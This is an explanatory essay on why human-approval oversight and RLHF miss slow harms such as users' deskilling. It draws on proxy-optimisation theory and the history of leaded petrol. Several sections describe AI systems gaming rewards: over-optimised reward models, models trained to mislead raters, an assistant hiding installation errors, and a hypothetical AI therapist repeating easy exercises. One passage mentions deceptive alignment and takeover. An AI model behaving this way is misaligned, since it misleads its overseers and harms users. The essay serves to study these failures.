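# How human oversight of AI misses slow and unmeasured harms

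## What human approval measures and what it leaves out

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means people judging how an AI system behaves in order to train, approve, correct or withdraw it. With chatbots and other assistants that run on large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to generate text), people mostly judge individual answers. They read a reply and say whether it is good, or compare two replies and say which is better. This catches many problems that are visible in the text, such as wrong sums, insults and dangerous instructions.

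People can get worse at their work while an AI assistant gives them excellent answers. Suppose an analyst at an insurance firm has an assistant write her database queries. The queries run, the explanations are clear, and she rightly gives every answer a thumbs-up. Before she had the assistant, she wrote such queries herself in ten minutes. A year later, the service goes down and she has to write one again. It takes her twenty-five minutes and contains a mistake she would once have caught.

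She is losing a *capacity*, something a person can do or judge without the AI, such as a skill, persistence at a hard problem or independent judgement. Her case is usually called *deskilling*, the loss of a skill because a tool now does the work that used to exercise it. It is also a *slow harm*, damage that is too small to notice in one interaction but accumulates over many. Losing a skill is not always harmful. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) gives the calculator as an example of a tool that took over mental work with little or no harm to adults who already knew their arithmetic. The analyst's loss matters because she still needs the skill, both during the outage and whenever she has to check a query.

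### From ratings to a trained model

Ratings shape an assistant's behaviour mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people are predicted to rate highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) breaks the method into three steps.

1. Developers take a model that already writes fluently, have it produce two answers to the same request, and ask a person which is better. They repeat this many times. A *rater* is anyone whose judgement feeds into training or release, whether a paid annotator, an expert tester or a user pressing thumbs-up.
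2. They fit a *reward model*, a second program that takes an answer and returns a number $r$, so that the numbers reproduce the choices. A common form sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at $1/(1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))})$. Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of 1 predicts that A wins about 73% of the time.
3. They train the original model, now called the policy, to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

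The reward model is needed because training produces far more answers than people could read. Training optimises the model's score as a *proxy*, or stand-in, for what people want.

What human approval measures depends on what the rater looks at in step 1. According to *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), the founding work on RLHF assumed that people can judge behaviour on the spot, so a quick comparison is enough and nobody needs to measure how the output performs once someone acts on it. This assumption has lasted partly because of cost. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models on users' well-being, points out that labels from a single session are cheap to collect and easy to optimise, while longer-run outcomes are hard to turn into a steady training signal.

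Companies also use signals and checks besides human approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the reward signals for ChatGPT are based on whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with a written specification, and whether users like them. Before release, staff run a candidate model on fixed test sets in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, and internal experts spend hours talking to it. Safety evaluations focus mostly on direct harms by malicious users, but also cover answers on subjects such as suicide and health. The company then gives the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions in live use, and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

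Nothing on that list measures what a user can do without the assistant. Usage patterns come closest to measuring an effect on people, but they may well make harm look like success, since an analyst who has become slow at writing queries has more reason to come back. A second round of approval also adds little independent evidence. Casper and colleagues observe that developers usually evaluate a reward model with the same signal that trained it, human approval, so failures in training and evaluation occur together.

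Release testing has since widened. Anthropic's July 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 5 covered user wellbeing, child safety and bias. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than its predecessor to difficult requests drawn from real traffic and from testers' deliberate attacks. But the results in both summaries describe the models' replies, which don't show whether an analyst's skill has changed.

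### Three ways to miss a harm

An *unmodelled variable* is something people care about that is missing from both the proxy and the tests they use to judge a system. It can be missing because nobody asks about it, the output does not show it, or it appears only later.

The flattery in OpenAI's ChatGPT update of April 2025 was visible in the replies, but the company had no release test for it. Other problems are hidden even from a user who checks for them. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe an assistant that installs software and can redirect error messages so that they never reach the screen. If the installation fails and the assistant hides the errors, the user sees the same clean log as after a success. If the user tends to take a clean log as a sign of success, training favours hiding the errors. Approval can also come too early to reflect the outcome.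 Someone who asks whether to replace an old boiler can read all of the advice and care about getting it right, but nobody knows how good the advice was until winter.

A capacity can slip through all three gaps at once.

Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the technical documentation of seven families of models from 2022 to 2025, along with the proceedings of leading AI conferences. Among some 18,000 conference papers in 2025, they found ten on threats to cognitive or mental health and none on deskilling. They may have missed some, because they searched only titles and abstracts for a few terms such as "deskill" and "offload" and could not check the results by hand. Their search would have missed a paper on students who learn less, for example. They also cite a good deal of research on lost skills from medicine, education and the study of work, so researchers do study the problem, but mostly outside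 the venues that publish methods for building these models.

Raters can't see an answer's effect on skill in its text, because that effect depends on how the person uses the answer. Two analysts can receive the same query, and one reads it line by line and works out why the join is there while the other just pastes it in. A rater who sees only the query can't tell which of them learned something. The effect also comes late, because skills fade partially and gradually as people practice less.

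Closing only one of these gaps does not help much. If the rating form asked whether an answer preserved the user's skills, raters would be guessing. Raters who saw the whole conversation would learn what the user did with the assistant, but not what the user could do alone. Someone who inspected the analyst's queries after a year would find good queries, because the assistant wrote them. To detect a lost skill, somebody has to think of the skill, wait long enough for it to change, and then test the person without the assistant.

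### Other failures that resemble this one

RLHF has several better-known failures, and the remedies for those do not address what human approval leaves out. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses three quantities that help distinguish these failures: the true quality of an output, the rating a human gives it, and the score from the reward model.

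A reward model's score can drift away from human ratings during training. In what researchers call *reward-model over-optimisation*, training finds answers that the reward model overvalues, and the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mentions models that repeated rare words because a quirk of the reward model favoured them. He also reproduces an experiment that split a set of human preferences in half and fitted one reward model to each half. After roughly 150,000 training samples, gains on the reward model used for training stopped carrying over to the other. Unlike a model that overfits by memorising its training examples and doing badly on new ones, an over-optimised model does get better at earning the score, but the score is the wrong target. Penalising the model for moving away from its original version and using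 several reward models together reduce the problem, though Lambert thinks RLHF can never wholly escape it. However, his example of the true goal is "actual user satisfaction", and by that standard an assistant that satisfied its users while eroding their skills would not count as over-optimised.

A different problem arises when raters misjudge what is in front of them. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to check a model's answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program. In three set-ups, RLHF raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed correctness. With one of the reward models, raters went from accepting 41% of the wrong answers about the passages to accepting 65%. This is a serious failure of oversight, but the evidence against the wrong answers was available. The people who built the question set had established the correct answers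 by giving several readers unlimited time. Raters would learn nothing about the analyst from the analyst's query, however long they studied it.

The AI safety literature describes a hypothetical scenario called deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well under observation while planning a later takeover. Lang and colleagues distinguish this deliberate deception from their own subject, misleading behaviour that results from training on what the human can see. Deskilling can happen without either, since the assistant in the example hides nothing and its answers are correct.

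### If the prediction of approval were perfect

Suppose a reward model predicts every rater's verdict on every possible answer, raters never misjudge the answers they read, and the AI trained with it has no harmful aims. An analyst who relies on that AI could still lose her skill, because the raters judge only the answers, not how relying on them affects her over time.

Lang and colleagues study raters who see only part of what happens, in cases where the same events always produce the same observations. They prove that even with infinitely many comparisons, the policy that RLHF treats as optimal is the one whose behaviour looks best to the human, given what the human believes about the unseen part. Unlimited data would make the estimate of approval exact, but would not make it an estimate of benefit. A rater who knew precisely how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly about its consequences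 could give correct feedback without observing anything, though Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic. To judge the effect on people's skills, such a rater would already have to know which kinds of help erode them.

A small calculation shows what is at stake. Let $q$ be the quality of an answer on a scale from 0 to 1, $d$ the fraction of a skill that it costs the user for good, and $c$ the worth of the whole skill, counted in perfect answers. The user's real benefit is

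$$V = q - c\,d.$$

The assistant can give the analyst a finished query ($q = 0.9$, $d = 0.001$) or a half-finished one with a hint ($q = 0.8$, $d = 0$). Ratings track $q$, so the finished query is rated higher whatever the value of $c$. But the half-finished query has the higher $V$ if the skill is worth more than a hundred perfect answers, as it may well be for somebody who writes queries for a living.

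Training for approval can erode people's skills without anyone intending it. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, along with whatever traits tend to accompany a high score. The same holds when users are the raters. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) cites a system whose reward model predicts whether people in live traffic will react positively. If raters preferred answers that teach, training for approval would build skills. But when the proxy leaves out a capacity, it does not protect that capacity. Damage then depends on whether the answers people like also tend to erode it or, as in a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, on whether the omitted thing competes for resources with what the proxy rewards.

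Replacing raters with written rules would not obviously change this. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, observe that methods which train a model to follow explicit principles still mostly assess isolated outputs. They also raise a problem with the remedy. An assistant that withholds half of the query the analyst asked for is overruling her, based on someone else's view of what is good for her.

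### Small losses that add up

A skill is a *stock*, like the water in a bath, and the amount each session adds or removes is a *flow*. People rate single sessions, and those ratings don't measure how much skill a person has.

Suppose, for illustration, that each session with the assistant reduces the analyst's remaining skill by 0.1%. After one session she keeps 99.9%, a change far too small to detect if her score on a query-writing test varies by a few points from day to day with sleep and luck. After 51 sessions she keeps 95%. After 250, about a working year at one session a day, she keeps $0.999^{250} = 0.78$, a loss of about 22%. Averaging the session ratings would not reveal this loss, because if all 250 sessions were rated "excellent", the average would be "excellent" too.

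The sum assumes that nothing refills the bath. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, build a mathematical model in which practice restores skill and delegation drains it. Skill $\theta$ runs from 0 to 1, and $p$ is the share of tasks that a learner hands to the AI. If $p$ stays fixed, skill settles at

$$\theta^{\infty} = \frac{1-p}{1-p+\Delta p},$$

where $\Delta$ is the strength of the decay. At $\Delta = 2$, the value in their illustrations, a learner who delegates 10% of the work ends up at 0.82, and one who delegates 30% at 0.54.

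In the full model, however, $p$ changes as people delegate more when the AI's work is better than their own and less when it isn't. They end up with either full skill and no delegation or no skill and total delegation, and a small difference at the start can decide which. With a more capable AI, more starting points lead to no skill and total delegation.

In one of Huang and Vishnoi's illustrations, a learner starts at skill 0.4 and hands 30% of the tasks to an AI of skill 0.5, with error measured as $(1-\text{skill})^2$. Working alone, the learner starts with an error of 0.36. Delegation immediately lowers the average error to 0.33, and it falls to 0.25 once the learner has lost their own skill and the AI does everything. An evaluator who judged only the output would see an improvement. But without the AI, the same learner would have practised until the error approached zero. That assumption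 is optimistic, since few people reach perfection through practice, and Huang and Vishnoi offer the model as a qualitative picture that they have not fitted to real learners.

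## A mathematical model of objectives that omit something

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a learner loses skill because delegation replaces practice. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a more general situation, in which an AI system improves some of the things people value and its objective leaves out the rest. They ask when this makes people worse off than before the system started.

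In the model, the state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, one for each attribute that people value. True utility $U(s)$ rises with each attribute if the others stay the same. Increasing any attribute uses up some limited resource, such as time, money or attention. The constraint $C(s) \le 0$ expresses this limit, and $C$ also rises with each attribute. Each attribute $s_i$ has a floor $b_i$ below which it cannot fall.

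People can't write down everything they value, so they give the system a proxy $\tilde U$ that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$. The system then changes the world step by step, always within the constraint, until the proxy reaches its highest attainable value. If there is no highest value, the proxy keeps rising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing else about how the system works. The system has no hidden aims and makes no mistakes about the proxy, so any harm comes from what the proxy leaves out.

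For an AI assistant, the proxy could be the predicted rating of its answers, and the omitted attributes could include the user's skill. If the tests also omit the user's skill, it is an unmodelled variable.

### Why omitted attributes fall to their floors

Theorem 1 covers the case where the world settles into a final state $s^*$. In that state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value.

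The proof is an exchange argument. Suppose the system has settled at the proxy's maximum while some omitted attribute $k$ is still above its floor. Lowering $k$ slightly frees some of the resource, which the system can use to raise an attribute $j$ that the proxy includes. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy value, because $j$ went up and the proxy ignores $k$. This contradicts the assumption that the system was at the proxy's maximum.

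Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that people might still be better off in this final state, if they gain more from the included attributes than they lose on the others. Their example of a system that recommends online content shows how a gain can turn into a loss. Its designers care about advertising revenue ($A$), how meaningful users' interactions are ($B$), the variety of the content ($C$) and the well-being of the community ($D$). Utility is the sum $A+B+C+D$. The example represents the limits on users' attention and screen space by requiring that the squares of the four numbers add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers put only $A$ and $B$ into the proxy.

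Suppose the floors are zero and the system starts at $(1, 1, 7, 7)$, since a feed in random or chronological order begins with plenty of variety and well-being. Suppose also that the system raises $A$ and $B$ together, lets $C$ and $D$ fall together, and always uses the whole budget.

| State $(A, B, C, D)$ | Proxy $A+B$ | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (3, 3, 6.40, 6.40) | 6 | 18.8 |
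| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) | 12 | 19.5 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises at every step in the table, while utility rises to 20 and then falls below where it started. This happens because raising $A$ lowers $C$ by more as $A$ grows. Near the start, a small rise in $A$ lowers $C$ by only a seventh as much. At $(5, 5, 5, 5)$ it lowers $C$ by the same amount, and at $(7, 7, 1, 1)$ by seven times as much. The last step in the table raises the proxy by 1% and lowers utility by about 12%.

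The early gains are real, but they are not evidence of later safety here, because the same process produces both the gain and the loss. If the designers had measured all four attributes at $(5, 5, 5, 5)$, they would have found people better off overall and might have wrongly concluded that the proxy was safe to keep optimising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated the example with every possible pair of attributes as the proxy, and optimising any of them eventually reduced utility.

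### How bad the outcome can get

The fall from 16 to 14.1 is small because the floors of zero limit the damage. Theorem 2 deals with lower floors. For any level of utility, however low, fully optimising the proxy eventually takes utility down to that level or below it if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy, provided that a condition called *compactness* is met.

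Compactness requires that, ignoring the floors, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least $u$ form a closed and bounded set for every $u$. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or has utility below $u$.

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026), a critical study of the model, illustrates the condition with two small examples. In one, people value happiness $x$ and beauty $y$ equally, so utility is $x+y$. The constraint is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and the proxy is $x$ alone. With floors of zero, the system drives beauty to 0 and happiness to 4.25. If the floor for beauty were $-10$ instead, the system would lower beauty to $-10$ for a gain of only 0.07 in happiness, and utility would be about $-5.7$. Each further reduction in beauty adds less happiness than the last, but it still improves the proxy.

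In his other example, the constraint is $x + y \le 5$, utility is $x + 2y$, and the proxy is $y$. Each unit of $x$ that the system gives up buys a unit of $y$, which is worth twice as much, and this stays true however long the trade goes on. Compactness fails, and optimising the proxy also maximises utility. So the harm depends on trades that start out worthwhile and stop being so. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell express this through an attribute's *sensitivity*, the utility gained per unit of resource put into it:

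$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}.$$

Under some further technical conditions, compactness holds if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows.

Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition for explaining harm. It is too weak to guarantee harm, because the floors may be high enough to prevent a loss. In his happiness example, people who start at $(2, 2)$ go from a utility of 4 to 4.25. The condition is also too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a worst possible value, and a proxy can do harm under those functions too.

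He proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Theorem 1 then implies that full optimisation ends in a loss. For the analyst whose assistant writes her database queries, the condition would mean that even the best answers could not make up for her having no skill left. That is more plausible if she must check the queries than if she only reads the results.

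Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. The recommender doesn't satisfy it, because if only $D$ were zero, the other three attributes could reach 5.77 each, for a utility of 17.3. People still end up worse off because the system drives both $C$ and $D$ to zero.

### Do help and skill compete?

The exchange argument works only if lowering an omitted attribute frees a resource that can raise the proxy. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) takes as an explicit axiom that this resource is limited. The paper adapts a 1991 model by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, in which workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. In Wang and Huang's version, an AI system divides a finite budget of effort, such as computation, among the qualities of its output.

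They also allow for a system that has partly adopted its designers' true goal. Such a system puts some effort into the unmeasured qualities, but too little. Suppose two qualities matter equally, each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and only one is measured. If the system weights the evaluation and the designers' true goal equally, it spends 20% of its effort on the unmeasured quality, when the best share would be 50%.

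This could explain why an assistant polishes its prose and neglects the facts, because both use the same computation. But the analyst maintains her skill through her own practice, not the assistant's computation, so the scarce resource is her working time, or the supply of queries she could write herself.

Help and skill compete for that resource when she keeps her skill by doing the tasks that the assistant takes over, and when people rate finished work more highly than work left for her to do. If ten queries come in one afternoon, each query the assistant writes leaves one fewer for her to write. As the assistant takes over more of them, it earns more approval and she gets less practice, which is the trade-off in the proof.

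They don't compete if the assistant does work that would never have exercised the skill, such as translating a manual from a language she has no wish to learn. They also don't compete if she gets enough practice elsewhere, or if the help itself makes her practise, as a tutor's hints can. In the recommender example, suppose $A$ and $B$ had a separate budget of 50. The system would raise them to 5 each and gain nothing by lowering $C$ and $D$ from 7, so utility would rise from 16 to 24.

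Even without competition, the assistant might still erode the skill as a side effect, since the proxy does not protect it.

### How far does optimisation go?

Both theorems describe the long run. Neth notes that they don't establish how soon the harm arrives, because that depends on the path the system takes. A system that stops early may do only good. In the recommender example, stopping at $A + B = 10$ gives the best possible result.

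*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a result of this kind, called Goldilocks' Law. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed objective defined over outcomes ends in catastrophe unless its designers convey an impractically large amount of information about what they want. But even if they convey very little, some combination of a proxy objective and a degree of restraint does better than the best policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of people's preferences.

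Developers already apply this kind of restraint when they penalize a model for drifting from the original, and they can also stop training early. But it is hard to know when to stop. In the table, the proxy rises steadily through the point where utility peaks, so someone watching only the proxy would have no reason to stop there.

Slow harms pose a further difficulty because these methods limit how much training changes the model but not how often people use it. A model that stays close to its original version could still write every one of the analyst's queries for a year. Her skill depends on how much practice she has lost, and that loss can keep growing after training has ended.

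### Leaving the omitted attributes alone

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider requires the system to leave every omitted attribute unchanged. If the proxy also values the included attributes as people do, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility.

This prevents the loss, but it can also prevent the benefit. In the recommender example, holding $C$ and $D$ at 7 uses 98 of the 100 units in the budget. $A$ and $B$ already use the other 2, so the system can't improve anything. If the system started at $(1, 1, 5, 5)$ instead, half of the budget would be available for $A$ and $B$, and the system could reach $(5, 5, 5, 5)$, raising utility from 12 to 20 without changing the omitted attributes.

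Researchers have tried to approximate this rule with *impact penalties*, which lower a system's score when it changes the world. Armstrong and Levinstein, whose proposal Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell discuss, would compare the likely state of the world with what it would have been if the AI had never existed. Such a penalty is meant to cover things nobody thought to list, but it can only count changes that appear in the description of the world it uses. If an assistant's penalty depends on which files and databases it alters, the analyst's skill can fall to nothing without lowering the assistant's score. To protect her skill, the designers would have to measure it or use a description of the world detailed enough to include it.

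Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect the rule to be hard to implement, because there are probably many omitted attributes and nobody knows all of them.

### Revising the proxy

In the other remedy, people check at regular intervals how the world has changed, and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off.

Regular intervention alone does not guarantee a good outcome, because a system could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone had time to react. The safest choice would be to switch such a system off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the assumption that the system is *efficient*, which means that it lowers omitted attributes only as much as its gains in the proxy require.

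People can then build the proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivities, the ones that currently give the most utility per unit of resource. Near the current state, any increase in this proxy also increases utility. Further away, the sensitivities may have changed, so people have to revise the proxy before the system gets that far. This works only if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to respond and doesn't interfere with the revisions.

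In the recommender example, an attribute with value $s_i$ has sensitivity $1/(2s_i)$. At the start this is 0.5 for $A$ and $B$ and about 0.07 for $C$ and $D$, so the designers chose the right proxy for that moment. At $(5, 5, 5, 5)$ all four sensitivities equal 0.1, and the designers should have stopped using the proxy then instead of keeping it.

Combining the two remedies does even better in theory. At each revision, people let the system trade the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one while it holds the others fixed. If the constraint and utility are smooth and regular enough, this leads to the best feasible state. From $(1, 1, 7, 7)$, the system could first trade $C$ against $A$ to reach $(5, 1, 5, 7)$, with a utility of 18, and then trade $D$ against $B$ to reach $(5, 5, 5, 5)$.

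However, to do this, people must observe every attribute, including the ones the current proxy omits, and know how much a change in each would matter. Neth objects that people use proxies because they cannot measure all of this, and that it is unclear why they would need a proxy if they could. He suggests a less demanding rule, in which people need only notice whether things are getting better or worse overall, and stop the system when things get worse.

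Even this may be too much to ask when the harm is slow. Between $(5, 5, 5, 5)$ and $(6, 6, 3.74, 3.74)$, the proxy rises by 20% while utility falls by less than 3%. The analyst could easily think everything is improving, since her daily work goes well. Somebody would have to measure what she can do alone to use either remedy on her behalf.

### When the proxy leaves nothing out

Measuring her skill and adding it to the proxy would help only if the proxy gave it enough weight. In the recommender example, a proxy that includes all four attributes but counts $C$ and $D$ at a tenth of their true value has its maximum near $(7.04, 7.04, 0.70, 0.70)$. Utility there is 15.5, which still leaves people worse off than at the start.

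*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that a proxy can lead to a bad outcome even if it includes every attribute and gets only the trade-offs wrong. If a state is bad for people and no attribute can rise from it unless another falls, then some proxy that increases with every attribute still leads there. For the recommender, one such state is $(10, 0, 0, 0)$, where utility is only 10. The paper proves that such proxies exist but does not estimate how likely training is to produce one.

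A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding a step towards a goal as if it were the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a small example with three states. The system usually waits in an ordinary state that earns 0. From there it can try to reach an intermediate state, the means, succeeding with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step. The means earns $-1$ each time the system is there. From the means the system can move to the goal, which earns a large reward $M$, and then it returns to the ordinary state.

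For example, if $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 100$, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose that the proxy gives the goal its correct reward but gives the means $+1$ instead of $-1$, an error equal to a fiftieth of the goal's reward. Under the proxy, a full cycle then earns 101 in 102 steps, slightly less than 1 per step, while staying at the means forever earns exactly 1 per step. So the system stays at the means, and its true reward is $-1$ per step, the worst possible average.

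Marklund and colleagues prove that, in this example, any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends has this result if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough. The goal must be valuable but hard to revisit, and the means easy to repeat but worth little in itself. They have not proved this for other environments, and they think their exact definition of the confusion is probably too narrow for real ones.

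Ratings can produce this kind of error. When people compare two short clips of a system's behaviour, they may prefer the one that ends in a more promising position. Common training methods assume that people judged only what happened in the clip, so the reward model assigns reward to the position itself. Marklund and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must cross a ladder to get a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

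They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. In one standard treatment, patients practise resisting a compulsion, perhaps for a minute at first and then for longer. Suppose developers train the AI on choices between transcripts that professional therapists produced. The reward model might learn to reward each short success, and a cured patient would stop coming and provide no more. The AI could then get the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. A rater who read any single session would see a sensible exercise, but the patient would never learn to resist for longer. Marklund and colleagues expect that a well-meaning provider would notice and fix this behaviour, but the AI might then pursue another intermediate goal.

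## Leaded petrol and the argument that testing misses slow harms

Leaded petrol is an example of a product that worked as its makers promised while damaging something its buyers did not measure. It made engines run better, but the lead in the exhaust lowered people's cognitive ability, especially children's. More than fifty years passed before anyone measured that harm convincingly.

In 1921 General Motors was looking for a cure for engine knock, in which fuel ignites at the wrong moment in a cylinder, making the engine rattle and lose power. Its researchers found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped the knock. According to Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, cars running on the new fuel took the first three places in the 1923 Indianapolis 500. Drivers judged the fuel by how their cars ran, so they had good reason to approve of it.

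The first harm from leaded petrol was quick and visible. In the plants that made the concentrated lead compound, at least 13 workers died and more than 300 became psychotic. The makers suspended sales in May 1925. By then they had distributed about 300 million gallons of petrol containing the diluted compound, and nobody knew whether the exhaust was harming the public.

In a speech in April 1925, Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes the speech.

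### The official inquiry

The Surgeon General, who heads the US Public Health Service, appointed seven medical and scientific experts, who had about seven months to investigate. They studied men in south-western Ohio, where leaded petrol had first come into general use, rather than exposing new volunteers. Their findings are in the Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926).

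The investigators examined 252 men. Of these, 36 were drivers who used ordinary petrol and 77 were drivers who used leaded petrol. Another 21 were garage and filling-station workers who handled ordinary petrol, and 57 were workers who handled leaded. The other 61 worked in two factories with a known lead-dust hazard, and their results would show whether the tests could detect lead poisoning. The doctors didn't know which group a man belonged to. They measured the lead in his faeces, looked for speckling in his red blood cells, which lead can cause, and tested the strength of his forearm muscles.

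The two groups of drivers had almost identical results, with speckled cells in 12% of each. Garage workers who handled leaded petrol had absorbed slightly more lead than those who didn't, but had no detectable symptoms. Over 90% of the factory workers had speckled cells, and some had clear symptoms of poisoning. The committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for banning leaded petrol if the states regulated it properly.

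This was a careful study for its time, and it showed whether two years of ordinary use gave grown men recognisable lead poisoning. It could not show what leaded petrol did over twenty years, or what it did to children, because it included none. The examinations the committee lists include no test of memory, attention or intelligence, so lead could have slightly impaired every driver's thinking without changing any of the results.

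The committee warned that its sample was small and the exposure short, that widespread use might create very different conditions, and that even slight storage of lead might eventually cause less obvious chronic disease. It urged the government to continue the investigation.

*Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) recounts that the Public Health Service left further studies of leaded petrol to the industry, on the advice of Robert Kehoe. Kehoe was a physician hired by General Motors in 1924 who became medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive. At a conference in 1925, he had promised that the companies would stop selling it if anyone proved an actual hazard. Another doctor there proposed the opposite rule, that the companies should withhold it until somebody proved it safe. Under Kehoe's rule, a lack of evidence of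 harm counted in the product's favour, and for decades the industry paid for nearly all the research that could have provided such evidence.

Sales resumed in June 1926. By the early 1970s, American cars were emitting more than 270,000 tons of lead a year.

### Comparison groups that had absorbed lead too

Kehoe studied workers who handled tetraethyl lead at a plant in Dayton, Ohio, and compared them with workers at the same plant who did not. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was a normal constituent of the human body. When critics objected that his comparison group was contaminated, he went to a farming village outside Mexico City and found lead in the people there too, but they cooked and ate from pottery that contained lead.

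Such a comparison shows only the difference between a larger exposure and a smaller one. With lead this can hide most of the harm, because the first small amounts seem to do the most damage. *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* cites a study of young children which estimated that IQ falls by 7.4 points as lead in the blood rises from 0 to 10 micrograms per decilitre (µg/dl), and by another 2.5 points between 10 and 30. If a researcher compares children at 30 µg/dl with supposedly unexposed children at 10, the difference will be 2.5 points, about a quarter of the 9.9 points that the first group has lost. If both groups are at 30, the researcher will find no difference.

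A company could make the same mistake with an AI assistant. Suppose it compares the skills of analysts who use a new version with those of analysts who use the old one, and both versions write the analysts' queries for them. If the two groups are equally skilled, both may have lost the same amount of skill. To detect that loss, the company needs a holdout group that doesn't use the assistant at all.

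Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came across the problem while measuring the age of the Earth. His chemicals and his samples of soil and ice contained far more lead than theory predicted. He built an ultra-clean laboratory with filtered air and purified water so that he could measure small amounts of lead without contaminating his samples. Kehoe and others had worked in laboratories where the air contained lead, which raised the readings of all their samples.

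Patterson distinguished the *typical* level of lead, which most people have, from the *natural* level, which people would have without industrial pollution. Kehoe's word "normal" had conflated the two. *Lead*, an October 1965 Caltech article on Patterson's work, puts the average American's blood lead at 0.25 parts per million, or roughly 25 µg/dl. This was perhaps 100 times the natural level and half the level at which doctors began to recognise poisoning. A city dweller absorbed about 10 micrograms of lead a day from the air, compared with a natural 0.004 micrograms.

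Patterson inferred the natural levels from the chemistry of similar metals, since he had no uncontaminated people to measure. But he also had evidence of where the modern lead came from. Lead occurs in several isotopes, atoms of slightly different weight, and the mixture varies with the source. The mixture was the same in Los Angeles air, San Diego petrol and snow from a remote mountain in California, but different in lead that had settled on the nearby ocean floor in prehistoric times. He later studied ancient mummies, tuna from deep water and dated layers of Greenland ice.

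The two men also disagreed about what counted as harm. Kehoe held that a person either had lead poisoning or did not, and he had found none in young children below about 80 µg/dl. Patterson told a Senate subcommittee in 1966 that the body's response increases gradually with the dose, and that classical poisoning is only the extreme end. If he was right, a typical dose could be harming people whom doctors would call healthy.

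### The tooth study and the phase-out

Patterson had shown that people were carrying far more lead than was natural, but not that it affected their thinking. Needleman, Gunnoe and colleagues (1979), in *Deficits in Psychologic and Classroom Performance of Children*, looked for that effect in children who had not been diagnosed with lead poisoning. They measured lead in dentine, the hard tissue beneath a tooth's enamel. A blood test mostly reflects recent exposure, whereas the lead in a shed milk tooth reflects exposure in earlier years.

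Researchers compared 58 children with high lead levels in their teeth with 100 whose levels were low. The high-lead children did significantly worse on an IQ test, measures of how they processed speech and sounds, and a measure of attention. Earlier blood tests on some of the high-lead children had averaged about 35 µg/dl. US health authorities at the time treated 60 µg/dl as the threshold for concern, because symptoms become visible at about that level, according to *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children*.

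The study was not an experiment, so the children might have differed in other ways that affected their scores. Needleman and colleagues checked 39 other variables and found that none explained the differences in scores. A variable they didn't check could still have explained them, but a 1990 pooled analysis of twelve later studies also linked lead well below the old threshold to impaired thinking.

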